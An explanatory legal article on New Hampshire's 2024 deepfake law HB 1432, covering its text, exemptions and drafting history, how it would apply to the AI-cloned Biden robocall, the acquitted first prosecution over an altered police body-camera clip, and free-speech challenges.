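# New Hampshire's 2024 deepfake law (HB 1432)

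## What the law says and how it was written

HB 1432, a 2024 New Hampshire law, makes it a felony to create or spread a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to harm them. The act defines a deepfake as media in which a person's face, body or voice has been digitally altered so that they seem to be someone else, or to say or do something they never did. It also gives the person depicted a private right of action, meaning they can sue without waiting for the state to act, and bars some offenders from registering as lobbyists. Governor Chris Sununu signed it on 19 July 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025. The first prosecution ended in an acquittal in September 2026.

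In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a robocall, an automated telephone call that plays a recorded message, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary (Michigan Public, 2024). A full draft of HB 1432 existed three months before the call, and the House later cut the only part of the bill that dealt with election advocacy. The connection between the two is therefore looser than it appears in accounts of the act, which usually begin with the call. Guidry's *New Hampshire AI Legislation*, for instance, starts from the call and presents HB 1432 as one of four bills whose importance it underscores.

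### The crime

The criminal provision is RSA 638:26-a, in the fraud chapter of the Revised Statutes Annotated (RSA), New Hampshire's code of permanent laws. The state legislature, called the General Court, publishes the current text under the title *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*.

A person is guilty only if they act "knowingly". The section does not specify what they must know, but the natural reading is that they must know the material is a deepfake. On that reading, someone who forwards a fake recording believing it is real commits no crime.

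A person meets the section's conduct requirement by creating, distributing or presenting a deepfake. It therefore covers someone who emails a clip around an office or plays it at a meeting, as well as the person who made it. At least on paper, the section also covers someone who makes a deepfake for a harmful purpose and never shows it to anybody.

The deepfake must depict an "identifiable individual", a phrase the section does not define. The section does not limit its protection to private citizens, candidates or New Hampshire residents, but it does not cover a synthetic face that matches no real person.

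The definition of a deepfake covers "video, audio, or any other media", which includes still photographs. The word "altered" in the definition fits an edited recording well, such as a real video of a speech with new mouth movements and new words. It fits a voice clone generated from a typed script less well, because there is no original recording of those words to alter. A defence lawyer could therefore argue that the definition doesn't cover such a clone. A court could answer that the software altered the person's voice, a reading that suits the rest of the section better.

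The accused must also act with the purpose of "embarrassing, harassing, entrapping, defaming, extorting" or otherwise harming the depicted person's finances or reputation. Intent to embarrass is enough, which is a low bar for a felony. But the intended harm must fall on the person in the deepfake. If a fraudster clones a young man's voice to get money out of his grandmother, she is the target, and the grandson loses nothing. Other laws punish that kind of fraud, but RSA 638:26-a fits it badly, even though the section appears under the heading "Identity Fraud".

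The section opens with a definition of artificial intelligence, but the crime does not require its use. Someone who alters a photograph by hand in ordinary editing software commits the same offence as someone who uses a face-swapping model. The prosecution also does not have to show that anybody believed the deepfake or that it actually harmed the victim. A clip that most viewers recognise as fake can still be a felony if its maker meant to humiliate the person in it. The accused might argue that a crude enough fake falls outside the definition because the person does not "appear" to say or do anything, but the section contains no separate test of whether a reasonable viewer would be fooled.

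The offence is a class B felony, the lower of New Hampshire's two main felony grades. Under RSA 651:2 (New Hampshire General Court, *Sentences and Limitations*), a prison sentence for a class B felony has a maximum of no more than seven years and a minimum of no more than half the maximum, so the heaviest possible sentence is 3½ to 7 years. NHPR's *NH Rep. Bryan Morse convicted of sharing private sexual images without consent* (2026) gives the same range for a different class B felony. The judge may instead choose probation of up to five years, a discharge or a fine. The fine can reach $4,000 for an individual and $100,000 for a corporation or association, or double the gain if the offender profited.

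A separate class B felony applies when police arrest the person depicted because of what the deepfake shows. The section does not require that the offender intended an arrest. The offender must also pay the victim's legal expenses and defence costs. If the state paid for the defence because the victim could not afford it, the offender must repay the state.

### Lawsuits and lobbyists

The right to sue is in a different part of the code, RSA 507:8-j. In the final act, this section uses the same definition of a deepfake and list of harmful purposes, but it is narrower (New Hampshire General Court, *Bill Text*, 2024). A person may sue anyone who knowingly uses their likeness "to create a deepfake" for one of those purposes. The section does not mention distributing or presenting one.

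If an anonymous stranger makes a malicious deepfake and a neighbour knowingly spreads it, the neighbour could be prosecuted but, on the statute's plain wording, could not be sued under RSA 507:8-j. The victim would have to rely on older claims such as defamation. This could be a serious gap, since the maker of an online fake is often much harder to find than the people who share it.

The law's civil section lets a plaintiff recover damages that result from the use of their likeness, so a plaintiff, unlike a prosecutor, has to prove a loss. The section sets no minimum award and does not provide for lawyers' fees or a court order to take the deepfake down. It does not require a criminal conviction before a plaintiff can sue.

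RSA 15:1, VI bars the secretary of state from accepting a lobbyist registration from any person or firm with a conviction under RSA 638:26-a or a judgment against it under RSA 507:8-j, if the matter related to that person's or firm's lobbying. The bar would apply to a lobbyist convicted or found liable for making a deepfake of a legislator to win a vote, but presumably not to one whose deepfake was of a former spouse. The act sets no end date for the bar.

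### The exemptions

The crime and the civil claim share four exemptions. One exempts online services "for content provided by another party". It takes its key term, "interactive computer service", from Section 230 (47 U.S.C. 230), the federal provision that shields such services from most liability for what their users post. The exemption plainly covers a social network that hosts a user's deepfake. It is less clear whether it covers an image generator that produces a deepfake at a user's request, because the service creates the picture from the user's prompt. Even without the exemption, a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself knew what it was making and meant to harm the person depicted.

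News organisations may publish a deepfake in a genuine news report if the deepfake is a subject of the report and the report clearly acknowledges that there are questions about the deepfake's authenticity. A broadcaster that airs a fake clip as real footage does not meet these conditions, but it would probably not be liable if it believed the clip was real, because it would not have acted knowingly.

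Broadcasters, publishers and websites are also exempt when someone pays them to run an election communication, as long as they do not remove or modify any disclaimer from its creator or sponsor. The exemption does not cover the campaign that made the advertisement, and it does not require the campaign to supply a disclaimer. A station that receives an advertisement without a disclaimer can therefore run it and remain exempt.

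The last exemption covers satire and parody, which the act does not define, and media whose production depends substantially on people's ability to impersonate someone "without reliance on artificial intelligence". This is the act's only operative rule in which the use of AI makes a difference. Grammatically, the AI condition applies to impersonation, so a parody remains exempt even if AI made every frame. An impressionist's unedited performance is hardly a deepfake, because nobody has digitally altered it, so the condition starts to matter when an impression also involves digital work. An actor who imitates a governor and has an editor adjust his hair colour is probably exempt, but one who runs his voice through an AI voice converter probably is not.

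None of the law's four exemptions covers a creator who labels a deepfake as fake. A label might help the defence argue that the creator had no harmful purpose or that the piece was parody, but a labelled deepfake made to humiliate someone still meets the definition of the crime. New Hampshire's separate election-deepfake law, HB 1596, is by contrast based on disclosure.

The civil section, RSA 507:8-j, shows a sign of quick drafting. Its news and election exemptions refer to a deepfake "prohibited by paragraph II", a phrase copied from the criminal section. But paragraph II of the civil section creates the right to sue and doesn't prohibit anything. A court would have little trouble understanding what the legislature meant.

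### From draft to act

The legislature's docket, in the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1432 (2024) Detail* (2024), together with the dated versions of the bill, gives this sequence, into which the robocall fits at the fourth date:

- **23 October 2023.** The earliest listed version, New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (2023), still has blanks for the bill's number, sponsor and committee. Its legal provisions are already those of the introduced bill.
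- **6 December 2023.** The introduced text appears under the name of Representative Greeson of Grafton County, for formal introduction on 3 January and referral to the House Judiciary Committee.
- **17 January 2024.** The docket carries notice of a public hearing.
- **21 January.** The Biden robocall goes out.
- **31 January.** The committee holds its hearing.
- **13 March.** The committee votes 20–0 for a rewritten bill, which the House passes on 21 March.
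- **22 May.** The Senate passes the bill with two amendments, and the House accepts them on 30 May.
- **19 July.** Sununu signs the bill, which becomes chapter 243 of the year's laws.
- **1 January 2025.** The act takes effect.

Both chambers used voice votes on the floor, so the docket contains no tally of individual members.

The governor signed HB 1432 on 19 July 2024, according to the legislature's docket. Staff entered the signature in the docket on 26 July, and some sources give that later date as the date of signature or passage. BillSponsor's *New Hampshire House Bill 1432* (2024), a page on a bill-tracking site, prints "Signed by Governor on Jul 26, 2024" above the docket line with the correct date. Akin's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024), a law firm's summary, gives 26 July as the date the bill passed, but both chambers had finished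 with it weeks earlier.

The bill changed a good deal before Sununu signed it. The table compares the introduced version, from the New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (December 2023), with the signed act.

| | Introduced, December 2023 | Signed, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Material covered | AI-made video or audio of something that did not happen | Any media with a digitally altered face, body or voice |
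| State of mind for the crime | Harmful purpose | Knowledge and harmful purpose |
| Arrest of the victim | Separate offence at the same level as the one behind the arrest, with a consecutive prison term | Separate class B felony, plus the victim's legal costs |
| Civil damages | Double salary for up to a year after a job loss; cap of $10 million per claim | Damages resulting from the use; no multiplier and no cap |
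| Election advocacy | Ban on AI deepfakes, with a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation | No ban |
| Exemptions | None | Four |
| Lobbyist bar | Yes | Yes |

Representative Lynn's rewrite, the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2024-1100h to HB1432 (2024)* (2024), made nearly all of these changes by replacing everything after the bill's enacting clause. It narrowed the crime by adding "knowingly" and the exemptions, and widened it by dropping the AI requirement and covering distribution and presentation as well as creation. The new definition narrowed the crime in some ways and widened it in others. The introduced bill covered video or audio that someone "generated", which describes a voice clone exactly, and the doubt over "altered" dates from the House's new wording.

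The arrest provision became much milder. Under the introduced text, a person whose fake recording led police to arrest somebody for murder would have faced an offence at the level of murder. The rewrite had mixed effects for plaintiffs, since it removed both the guaranteed double award for a worker who lost a job over a deepfake and the cap that would have limited awards for enormous losses. The changes did not help officials estimate the cost. According to the fiscal note in the May version of the New Hampshire General Court's *Bill Text* (2024), as in the December note, the courts expected more criminal and civil cases but could not estimate how many.

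The deleted election section would have banned any AI deepfake of an identifiable person made to advocate, expressly or by implication, the success or defeat of a party, measure or candidate. It required no intent to harm, so it would have covered flattering deepfakes too. It would have applied all year round, with no exception for labelled material. Injured people could have sued for their actual losses or $1,000, whichever was greater, and for two to three times that amount if the violation was wilful or knowing. Winning plaintiffs would also have recovered their lawyers' fees, and private individuals could have sought an injunction without posting a bond.

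The House removed the election section about two months after a deepfake had disrupted the state's own primary, most likely because HB 1596 was to cover elections and HB 1432 personal harm. No reasons are recorded in the docket, which lists only motions and votes, and the robocall does not appear there or in any of the amendments. The best clue is an op-ed of 27 March 2024, published six days after the House passed the rewritten bill. In Granite Post's *Deepfakes do not belong in our democracy* (2024), a cosponsor of HB 1596 cites the fake Biden audio as a reason to pass that bill and explains that its backers had "coordinated" it with HB 1432, described there as the bill on "defamatory deepfakes". HB 1596 also ended up at RSA 664:14-c, the number originally proposed for HB 1432's election section.

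The robocall played a modest role in HB 1432 at most. It cannot be the reason the bill exists, but it may have helped the bill pass, since the committee held its hearing ten days after the call and every vote with a recorded count was unanimous. Legislators who wanted to respond directly to the call had a separate bill for that.

The Senate changed only the exemption for online services, and it took two attempts. The House version had exempted any "provider or user" of such a service unless they had created the deepfake. Anyone who posts on a social network is a user of it, so a person could have knowingly reposted a vicious deepfake to ruin the person in it and still have been exempt. The ban on distributing deepfakes would then have covered little online. The Senate Judiciary Committee's version, the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2024-1871s to HB1432 (2024)* (2024), removed users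 from the exemption but exempted services outright. Read literally, it exempted even a service that had made the deepfake itself. On 15 May Senator Bradley had the bill taken off the consent calendar, the list of measures that a chamber passes together without debate. A week later the Senate adopted Senator Carson's floor amendment, the New Hampshire General Court's *Amendment 2024-2123s to HB1432 (2024)* (2024), which limited the exemption to other people's content and still left users out.

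People who repost deepfakes therefore have less protection than under the House bill. The online-services exemption does not protect them from a felony charge if they know the material is fake and share it to harm the person depicted. The change hardly affects civil suits, because RSA 507:8-j covers only creators. Reposters may still have a defence under Section 230, a federal law that protects users as well as providers when the content comes from someone else. It overrides conflicting state laws, so a defendant could raise it in a New Hampshire court even if the state exemption does not apply.

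## The Biden robocall, and whether the law would have covered it

### The call

Steve Kramer, a political consultant whose firm specialises in getting people out to vote, was behind the robocall of 21 January 2024. The previous November, he had asked Paul Carpenter, an associate and New Orleans magician, whether he could make an AI recording of President Biden's voice, according to the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) in a lawsuit over the call.

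The recording was quick and cheap to make. The fullest account is in the *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, fined Kramer. Kramer emailed Carpenter a script at 8:57 a.m. on the Saturday before the primary. Carpenter put it through text-to-speech software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and returned two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150.

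The imitation Biden used one of the president's favourite phrases, "What a bunch of malarkey", and told voters, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." It said that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again, and that "your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday". In fact, people who vote in a primary can still vote in November.

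On the Sunday evening, Voice Broadcasting, a Texas robocall company, dialled a list of likely Democratic voters that Kramer had supplied. By 7:12 p.m. it had made 9,581 calls. The caller ID showed a number belonging to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party who knew nothing about the scheme. The message also gave her number for opting out of future calls, so strangers started phoning her while she was out at dinner.

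Kramer picked Sullivan because she was helping to run a campaign to get voters to write in Biden, whose name was not on the New Hampshire ballot. At Biden's request, the Democratic National Committee (DNC) had taken away the state's traditional early place in the nominating calendar, but the state held an early primary anyway. Biden won it as a write-in candidate.

Kramer has said he wanted to warn the country about AI. He testified that he was worried about the lack of regulation and had made a New Year's resolution to act: "This is going to be my one good deed this year." Some of the evidence fits this. He told investigators he had chosen Sullivan partly for her media contacts, which would make sense for a publicity stunt. But he also acted like someone who didn't want to be found out. The morning after the calls, he sent Carpenter a news article about them with the comment "shhhhhhh",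 and Carpenter says Kramer asked him to delete their emails. Kramer didn't publicly accept responsibility until a month after the calls, when Carpenter had already gone to the press.

### The criminal trial

In May 2024 the state charged Kramer with 13 felony counts of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour counts of impersonating a candidate, one of each for each of 13 people who had received the call. According to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024), five of them lived in Rockingham County, three in Belknap, three in Grafton and two in Merrimack.

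The jury heard only 11 counts of each offence, probably because two related cases were not consolidated with the others. The Belknap Superior Court's *Case Summary* (2024) marks some of the related cases for consolidation but those two only for cross-reference. They appear to be the Merrimack County cases, and leaving them out gives 11. It is unclear what became of them.

The voter-suppression law, RSA 659:40, III, forbids knowingly using "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information" to try to deter someone from voting. The impersonation law, RSA 666:7-a, applies to anyone who places a telephone call and "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office". Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to a year in jail.

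Kramer admitted arranging the calls, so the trial was about whether they broke these laws. His main argument was that the voter-suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the DNC had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. Ramer (2025), in *Consultant behind AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden goes on trial in New Hampshire*, reports that prosecutors tried to keep this argument out. Judge Elizabeth Leonard allowed it because the DNC's actions and Kramer's understanding of them were relevant to his intent. She also accepted as fact that the state had held its primary as defined by law, but jurors did not have to agree with her.

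The defence also argued that the message never told anyone not to vote, but the first half-dozen prosecution witnesses contradicted this. On the impersonation counts, it pointed out that the recording did not name Biden and that he was not a declared candidate in the primary.

On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every count. Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, writes that jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but the jury gave no reasons. Jurors may have accepted the straw-poll argument, or merely doubted that Kramer thought he was interfering with a real election. Kramer was not charged under HB 1432, so the verdict did not test that law.

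### The fine and the voters' lawsuit

The FCC's $6 million fine was for the false caller ID, not the fake voice. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids transmitting misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call contains. The agency verified a sample of 3,000 calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled it because the conduct was so serious.

Kramer never answered the allegations. The FCC's order gave him 30 days to pay, after which the agency could refer the debt to the US Department of Justice. In June 2025 he told the Associated Press that he would not pay, and there appears to be no later report of a payment. Lingo Telecom, a carrier that put calls onto the phone network, agreed to pay $1 million. It had vouched for the caller ID without checking whether the caller had any link to Sullivan's number.

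In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, a group that promotes voting, sued Kramer, Lingo, Voice Broadcasting and its sister company Life Corporation in federal court. The national and New Hampshire Leagues filed the suit with three voters who had received the call. They sued under the Voting Rights Act's ban on intimidating voters, the federal law restricting robocalls, and two New Hampshire laws about political phone messages.

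Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation argued that the voters had no standing, meaning they had not suffered the kind of injury that lets someone sue. All three had realised that the call was fake and had voted. Judge Steven McAuliffe rejected the argument in March 2025. The Voting Rights Act covers attempts to intimidate, and he read the call as a threat that anyone who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November. In a passage quoted in Government Technology's *New Hampshire Judge Denies Dismissal of Biden Robocall Case* (2025), he wrote that the "clumsy and unsuccessful" nature of the attempts did not protect the defendants. But he refused a preliminary injunction.

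Voice Broadcasting and Life Corporation then settled. In the *Consent Judgment* (US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, 2025), they acknowledged that the call "had the potential to intimidate voters". They agreed to have staff listen to the recording for each calling campaign and to require a signed statement for every caller ID. The judgment awarded no damages.

Kramer never took part in the suit, so the plaintiffs asked for a default judgment. Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc found him liable on all four claims in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) and recommended $7,500 for each voter. That was $500 under the federal robocall law plus $2,000 under the state laws, all tripled because he had acted knowingly. His acquittal did not prevent this, since the civil claims rested on different statutes and a lower standard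 of proof. She also recommended a permanent nationwide injunction against deceptive election robocalls by Kramer. Nobody objected, and McAuliffe's *Order* (2025) approved the recommendation on 20 November.

The League of Women Voters overstates the result by calling it a "critical precedent". In a default judgment, the court takes the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, and nobody argues the other side. Saint-Marc also assumed, without deciding, that private people can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, which courts disagree on. The March ruling on standing is more useful to future plaintiffs because the companies contested that issue.

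### The same call under HB 1432

HB 1432 took effect almost a year after the robocall, and a state cannot punish someone for conduct that was not a crime at the time. No court has decided whether the act would cover an identical call made today, so the analysis below is based on the act's text.

Some of Kramer's defences would no longer help under RSA 638:26-a, the criminal section. It protects any "identifiable individual", so it would not matter that the recording omitted Biden's name or that Biden was not a declared candidate. One of the voters who sued recognised his voice immediately. The status of the primary would matter only as evidence of what the caller was trying to do.

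Carpenter's software generated the speech from a script, so the defence could question whether the voice was "digitally altered" and therefore covered by HB 1432's definition. It could point to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1596* (2024), the election-deepfake law from the same session, which refers to media that someone has "created or intentionally manipulated". HB 1432's definition has no equivalent of "created".

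The prosecution would answer that the software altered Biden's voice, even though it didn't edit a recording. The exemption for human impressionists supports this reading. If the definition covered only edits to genuine recordings, it would already exclude impressions, and there would be little reason to exempt them.

Ordinary usage also helps the prosecution. The FCC called this recording a deepfake, using a dictionary definition that refers to "altered and manipulated" recordings. The injunction against Kramer covers recordings that are "convincingly altered or manipulated", and it would make little sense if it didn't cover a repeat of his own call. Neither document interprets HB 1432, but both use "altered" in the sense a prosecutor would need. The prosecution probably has the stronger argument here, though the law's drafting leaves room for doubt.

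**Was the purpose to harm Biden?** This is the harder problem, because the intended harm must fall on the person depicted. Kramer said he wanted to provoke regulation, and the state said he wanted to keep voters at home, neither of which is a purpose of harming Biden.

A prosecutor could argue that harming Biden was part of the plan, and the act does not require that to be the only purpose. Biden had already angered New Hampshire by supporting the loss of its early primary, and a recording of him telling people to skip it could only have made that worse. If the call had worked, it would also have reduced his write-in vote, embarrassing a sitting president. Kramer had done paid work for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, although NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* notes that the Phillips campaign denied any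 involvement.

The defence has a strong reply. The call could deter Democrats only if they trusted Biden, and the script sounds like friendly advice from the leader of their party. Any damage to his reputation would have been a side effect, and foreseeing a side effect does not normally make it someone's purpose. The FCC found that Kramer intended to harm voters and Sullivan, but made no finding that he intended to harm Biden. It did not need to make one, so the absence of a finding proves little, but a prosecutor could not rely on the FCC's findings to show intent to harm Biden.

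The prosecutor probably could not rely on the harm to Sullivan instead. Kramer used her phone number, not her face or voice, so she was not the person in the deepfake. The act's list of harmful purposes includes "harassing", which on its own could mean harassing anybody. But the list ends with "or otherwise causing" harm "to the identifiable person", which suggests that the earlier purposes also involve harming that person.

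A prosecution of the same call would therefore probably fail to prove the required purpose, unless investigators found messages showing that the caller wanted to humiliate Biden. The election section that the House deleted from HB 1432 would have fit the call much better, because it covered election advocacy without requiring intent to harm, and the recording asked for help electing Democrats.

Only Biden could sue under RSA 507:8-j, the civil section, because the recording imitated nobody else. The voters, the League and Sullivan would have no claim under it. Biden would face the same dispute over purpose as a prosecutor would, though with a lower standard of proof. He would also have to show damages resulting from the deepfake, which would be difficult for a candidate who won the primary.

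The civil section of the New Hampshire General Court's *House Bill 1432-FN* (2024), unlike the crime, applies only to someone who uses a likeness "to create a deepfake", so Kramer could also argue that Carpenter created this one. Biden's lawyers would reply that Kramer wrote the script, chose the voice and paid for the work, and that a person can use a likeness to create something by hiring someone else to do it. Saint-Marc took a similar approach to the robocall law when she held Kramer responsible for calls that other companies had dialled for him.

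The broader reading of "create" seems better, because the narrow one would make the civil section easy to avoid. Carpenter told NBC News that he had no idea how Kramer would use the recording. If only the person who operates the software counts as the creator, a client with a harmful purpose could hire a technician without one, and the victim could sue neither of them under RSA 507:8-j.

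## The first prosecution: a police officer's altered voice

Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old motorcycle stunt rider from Gilford whose videos are widely watched online, was the first person charged under RSA 638:26-a. A state courts spokesperson confirmed this in October 2025, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. The deepfake in his case was a short clip, unrelated to elections or fraud, in which a police officer appeared to be a fan of his.

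### The video and the charges

On 14 February 2025, Cole allegedly posted a video to Instagram and Facebook that used body-camera footage from Laconia police officer John Skehan. The Laconia Daily Sun describes a clip in which a man, presumably Cole, sits on a bench in the police station. The officer asks whether he had a reason for "taking off" up the hill toward Weirs Beach, and whether he knew the others who were with him. Then the officer seems to say, "Jaxen, you are obviously the best at what you do," and adds that a video of Cole riding through snow "had me dying laughing". The caption read, "You think this cop will be my valentine?"

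The footage was apparently recorded when police arrested Cole for disobeying an officer. It is unclear how he got it. The police declined to release the original while the case was pending, but the altered version was still online in October 2025.

Cole first appeared in the district court in June 2025, and on 19 September a grand jury indicted him on two felony counts. He pleaded not guilty to both. The indictments accused him of creating, distributing and presenting an audio likeness of Skehan in order to embarrass or harass him or damage his reputation. The difference between the two counts is unclear from press reports of the indictments. They may have been for each platform, or one for making the clip and one for posting it. Neither is likely to have been for the act's separate felony of a deepfake that leads to the victim's arrest, since the clip did not show Skehan doing anything illegal.

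Alexander Smeaton, the assistant county attorney who prosecuted the case, said the legislature had passed the law because AI had made humiliating deepfakes "extraordinarily simple and potentially devastating to the victims". He called it "absolutely despicable" to use one against a police officer "for likes on social media", and said he was confident the law was constitutional.

Cole's lawyer, Allison Ambrose, replied that the legislature never intended the law to cover conduct like his, which she called "clearly protected as satire or parody" under the state and federal constitutions. Smeaton said his office had made Cole a reasonable plea offer and that Cole had rejected it. Ambrose would not say whether there had been an offer, and no terms are public.

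Jury selection was due to begin on 22 June 2026. Martin reported on 14 September, in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*, that the jury had acquitted Cole. The case was in Belknap Superior Court, where another jury had acquitted Steve Kramer over the Biden robocall the year before.

The verdict ended Cole's case but settled little about the law. Jurors do not explain a not-guilty verdict. The state cannot appeal one, so no higher court will use this case to interpret the act. No ruling by the trial judge would bind a judge in a later case.

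### Flattery, parody and proof of AI

The definition of a deepfake is less of a problem here than it would be with the robocall. If the allegations were right, Cole digitally altered the words in a genuine recording of Skehan, making the officer appear to say something he had never said.

It is harder to say whether Cole meant to embarrass Skehan. The invented words were compliments, but the crime depends on the maker's intent, not on whether the words are rude. An officer who is questioning a rider about taking off and suddenly gushes over his stunt videos looks unprofessional, or at least a bit foolish. Viewers might have thought less of Skehan if they believed the clip, and could still have laughed at him if they didn't. The valentine caption suggests that Cole wanted them to laugh.

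The defence had a good argument that the motive was self-promotion. The script mainly flatters Cole, presenting him as a rider so good that even the police admire him, and Smeaton's own remark about likes describes that motive. Any embarrassment to Skehan would then be a side effect, much like the harm to Biden in the robocall.

Cole's clip is still the stronger case for a prosecutor, because much of its humour comes from making the officer look silly. But the state must prove purpose beyond reasonable doubt, and reasonable people could see the clip as friendly teasing.

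The act does not define parody. A judge can end a case if no reasonable jury could convict, and can rule on constitutional objections. Otherwise the jury decides what counts as parody, using whatever definition the judge supplies.

That definition could determine the result. If a parody is any imitation that mocks its target, a policeman fawning over a suspect fits well enough. If viewers must also be able to recognise it as parody, Cole's clip is harder to classify. It opens like an ordinary police interview, uses real police footage, and has a caption that does not mention the altered sound. But the praise is so effusive that many viewers would have guessed it was fake.

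Ambrose's statement made one argument about what the act means and another about what the constitution allows. On the act's meaning, the defence could point to the parody exemption and to the crime's title, *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, since Cole was not trying to cheat anybody. The prosecution could reply that the list of forbidden purposes includes "embarrassing", which need not involve fraud. The legislature's docket records no reasons for the bill, so it helps neither side. A court would need to consider the constitutional argument only if it found that the parody exemption did not cover the clip.

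The state does not have to prove that AI made the voice, because the crime does not require AI. Cutting up Skehan's real words and rearranging them in ordinary audio software would have counted too. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026), published a few days after the verdict, presented the case as an example of how hard it is to prove that AI generated something, but this criticism mostly does not apply to the New Hampshire law.

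Alteration should also have been fairly easy to prove here, because the police had the original footage to compare with the clip. It would be harder to prove for a recording with no surviving original, such as one of a supposed private phone call. Sandle's worry has more force there, although the prosecution would still only have to prove that the recording was altered, not which tool altered it.

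Whether AI was used can matter because the act exempts impersonation without it. If a friend had imitated the voice to record the compliments and Cole had dubbed them over the footage, the exemption could apply. To rule that out, a prosecutor might need evidence that software had produced the voice. The act does not specify which side has to prove an exemption, and this could decide a case if the evidence about the voice is inconclusive. Smeaton described Cole's video as an AI deepfake, and Ambrose's public statement before the trial relied on parody and did not mention an impressionist.

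### Free speech and *Frese v. Formella*

The closest precedent on whether the crime is constitutional concerns New Hampshire's much older criminal defamation law, RSA 644:11. Police charged Robert Frese under it twice. In 2012 he posted on Craigslist that a local life coach's business was a scam and that the coach had distributed heroin. He pleaded guilty without a lawyer's advice and was fined $1,488, most of it suspended.

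In 2018 the Exeter police arrested Frese for calling a retiring officer the "most corrupt cop" he had known in online comments under a newspaper article. He also claimed that the former police chief had "covered up for a dirty cop", according to NHPR's *Exeter man loses bid to upend N.H.'s defamation law*. The state attorney general concluded that there was no evidence Frese knew his statements were false, and the police dropped the charges. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Frese v. MacDonald*, a summary of the lawsuit that followed, describes him as "twice convicted", but only the first case ended in a conviction.

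Frese sued to have the law struck down and lost. In *Frese v. Formella* (2022), Judge Jeffrey Howard of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Hampshire, rejected both of his arguments. The first was that the First Amendment forbids criminal defamation laws altogether. But in *Garrison v. Louisiana* (1964), the US Supreme Court had allowed states to punish even criticism of public officials if the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Frese admitted that *Garrison* defeated his claim and argued that it was time to revisit that decision, which only the Supreme Court can do.

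He also argued that the law was too vague. Howard disagreed, partly because courts and juries had applied similar standards for more than a century, and partly because the law requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *First Circuit* that he thought the ruling was "correct as a matter of current law".

The deepfake crime resembles criminal defamation. In the typical case, someone knowingly shows a person saying or doing something that never happened. If the clip fools people and damages the victim's reputation, a conviction would probably survive a challenge under *Frese*. But the deepfake crime is broader than criminal defamation and carries a far heavier penalty.

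| | Criminal defamation (RSA 644:11) | Deepfake crime (RSA 638:26-a) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Communicating information to someone | Creating, distributing or presenting a deepfake |
| Falsehood | Speaker must know the information is false | Media must be a deepfake, but need not deceive anybody |
| Harm | Speaker must know it will tend to expose the victim to public hatred, contempt or ridicule | Accused must intend embarrassment, harassment or another listed harm |
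| Grade | Class B misdemeanour | Class B felony |
| Heaviest penalty for an individual | $1,200 fine, no jail | 3½ to 7 years in prison |
| Right to a jury | No | Yes |

The state's biggest constitutional problem is that the deepfake crime does not require deception. A viewer who knows that a clip is fake is not misled about the person in it. *Garrison* denies protection to knowing and reckless falsehoods, so it gives a prosecutor little help against a clearly labelled deepfake or an obvious joke, even if the maker wanted to humiliate someone. It might have helped against Cole, depending on how people understood his video.

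Falsehood alone may not be enough either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which came up in the *Frese* opinions, the Supreme Court struck down part of the Stolen Valor Act, a federal law against lying about military honours. Justice Breyer warned that such laws could lead to prosecutions for "bar stool braggadocio". Defamation laws protect people's reputations, which is a stronger justification than preventing mere embarrassment. A fake video of a shy man singing karaoke, for example, might mortify him without lowering anyone's opinion of him.

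A vagueness challenge looks less promising. Howard noted that courts have found bans on "annoying" behaviour too subjective, and a defendant could say the same of "embarrassing". But the deepfake crime depends on the accused's purpose, not on how easily the victim is embarrassed. Purpose may be hard to prove, but Howard held that difficulty of proof does not make a law vague. The undefined exemption for satire and parody is a better target, since people have to guess what a court will count as parody.

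The state would also have trouble defending a conviction for a deepfake that its maker never showed to anyone. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), a case about altered images, the New Hampshire Supreme Court relied on the First Amendment to overturn a camp photographer's conviction for possessing child pornography. The comparison is imperfect because Zidel's crime was possession, while RSA 638:26-a requires a purpose of harming the person depicted. But a prosecutor would still have to explain why a private deepfake deserves less protection than Zidel's images.

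Even so, a court would not necessarily strike down the whole crime. AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1432 (Deepfakes)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws, shows that the act has a severability clause, which preserves the rest of a law if a court finds part of it invalid. The clause covers individual applications as well as provisions, so a judge could forbid prosecutions over labelled fakes and leave the law in force against deceptive ones.

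Judge Rogeriee Thompson agreed with the result in *Frese* because *Garrison* required it, but she wrote separately to attack criminal defamation laws in general. She argued that people use them selectively, and that the line between gossip and crime can depend on "the ego of the person offended". Her concern is relevant to Cole's case because, as in Exeter, a police department had brought a complaint over speech about one of its own officers. Cole's case had more safeguards, however. New Hampshire police can prosecute a misdemeanour without a prosecutor's approval, but Cole's felony case went through a county attorney, a grand jury and a trial jury.

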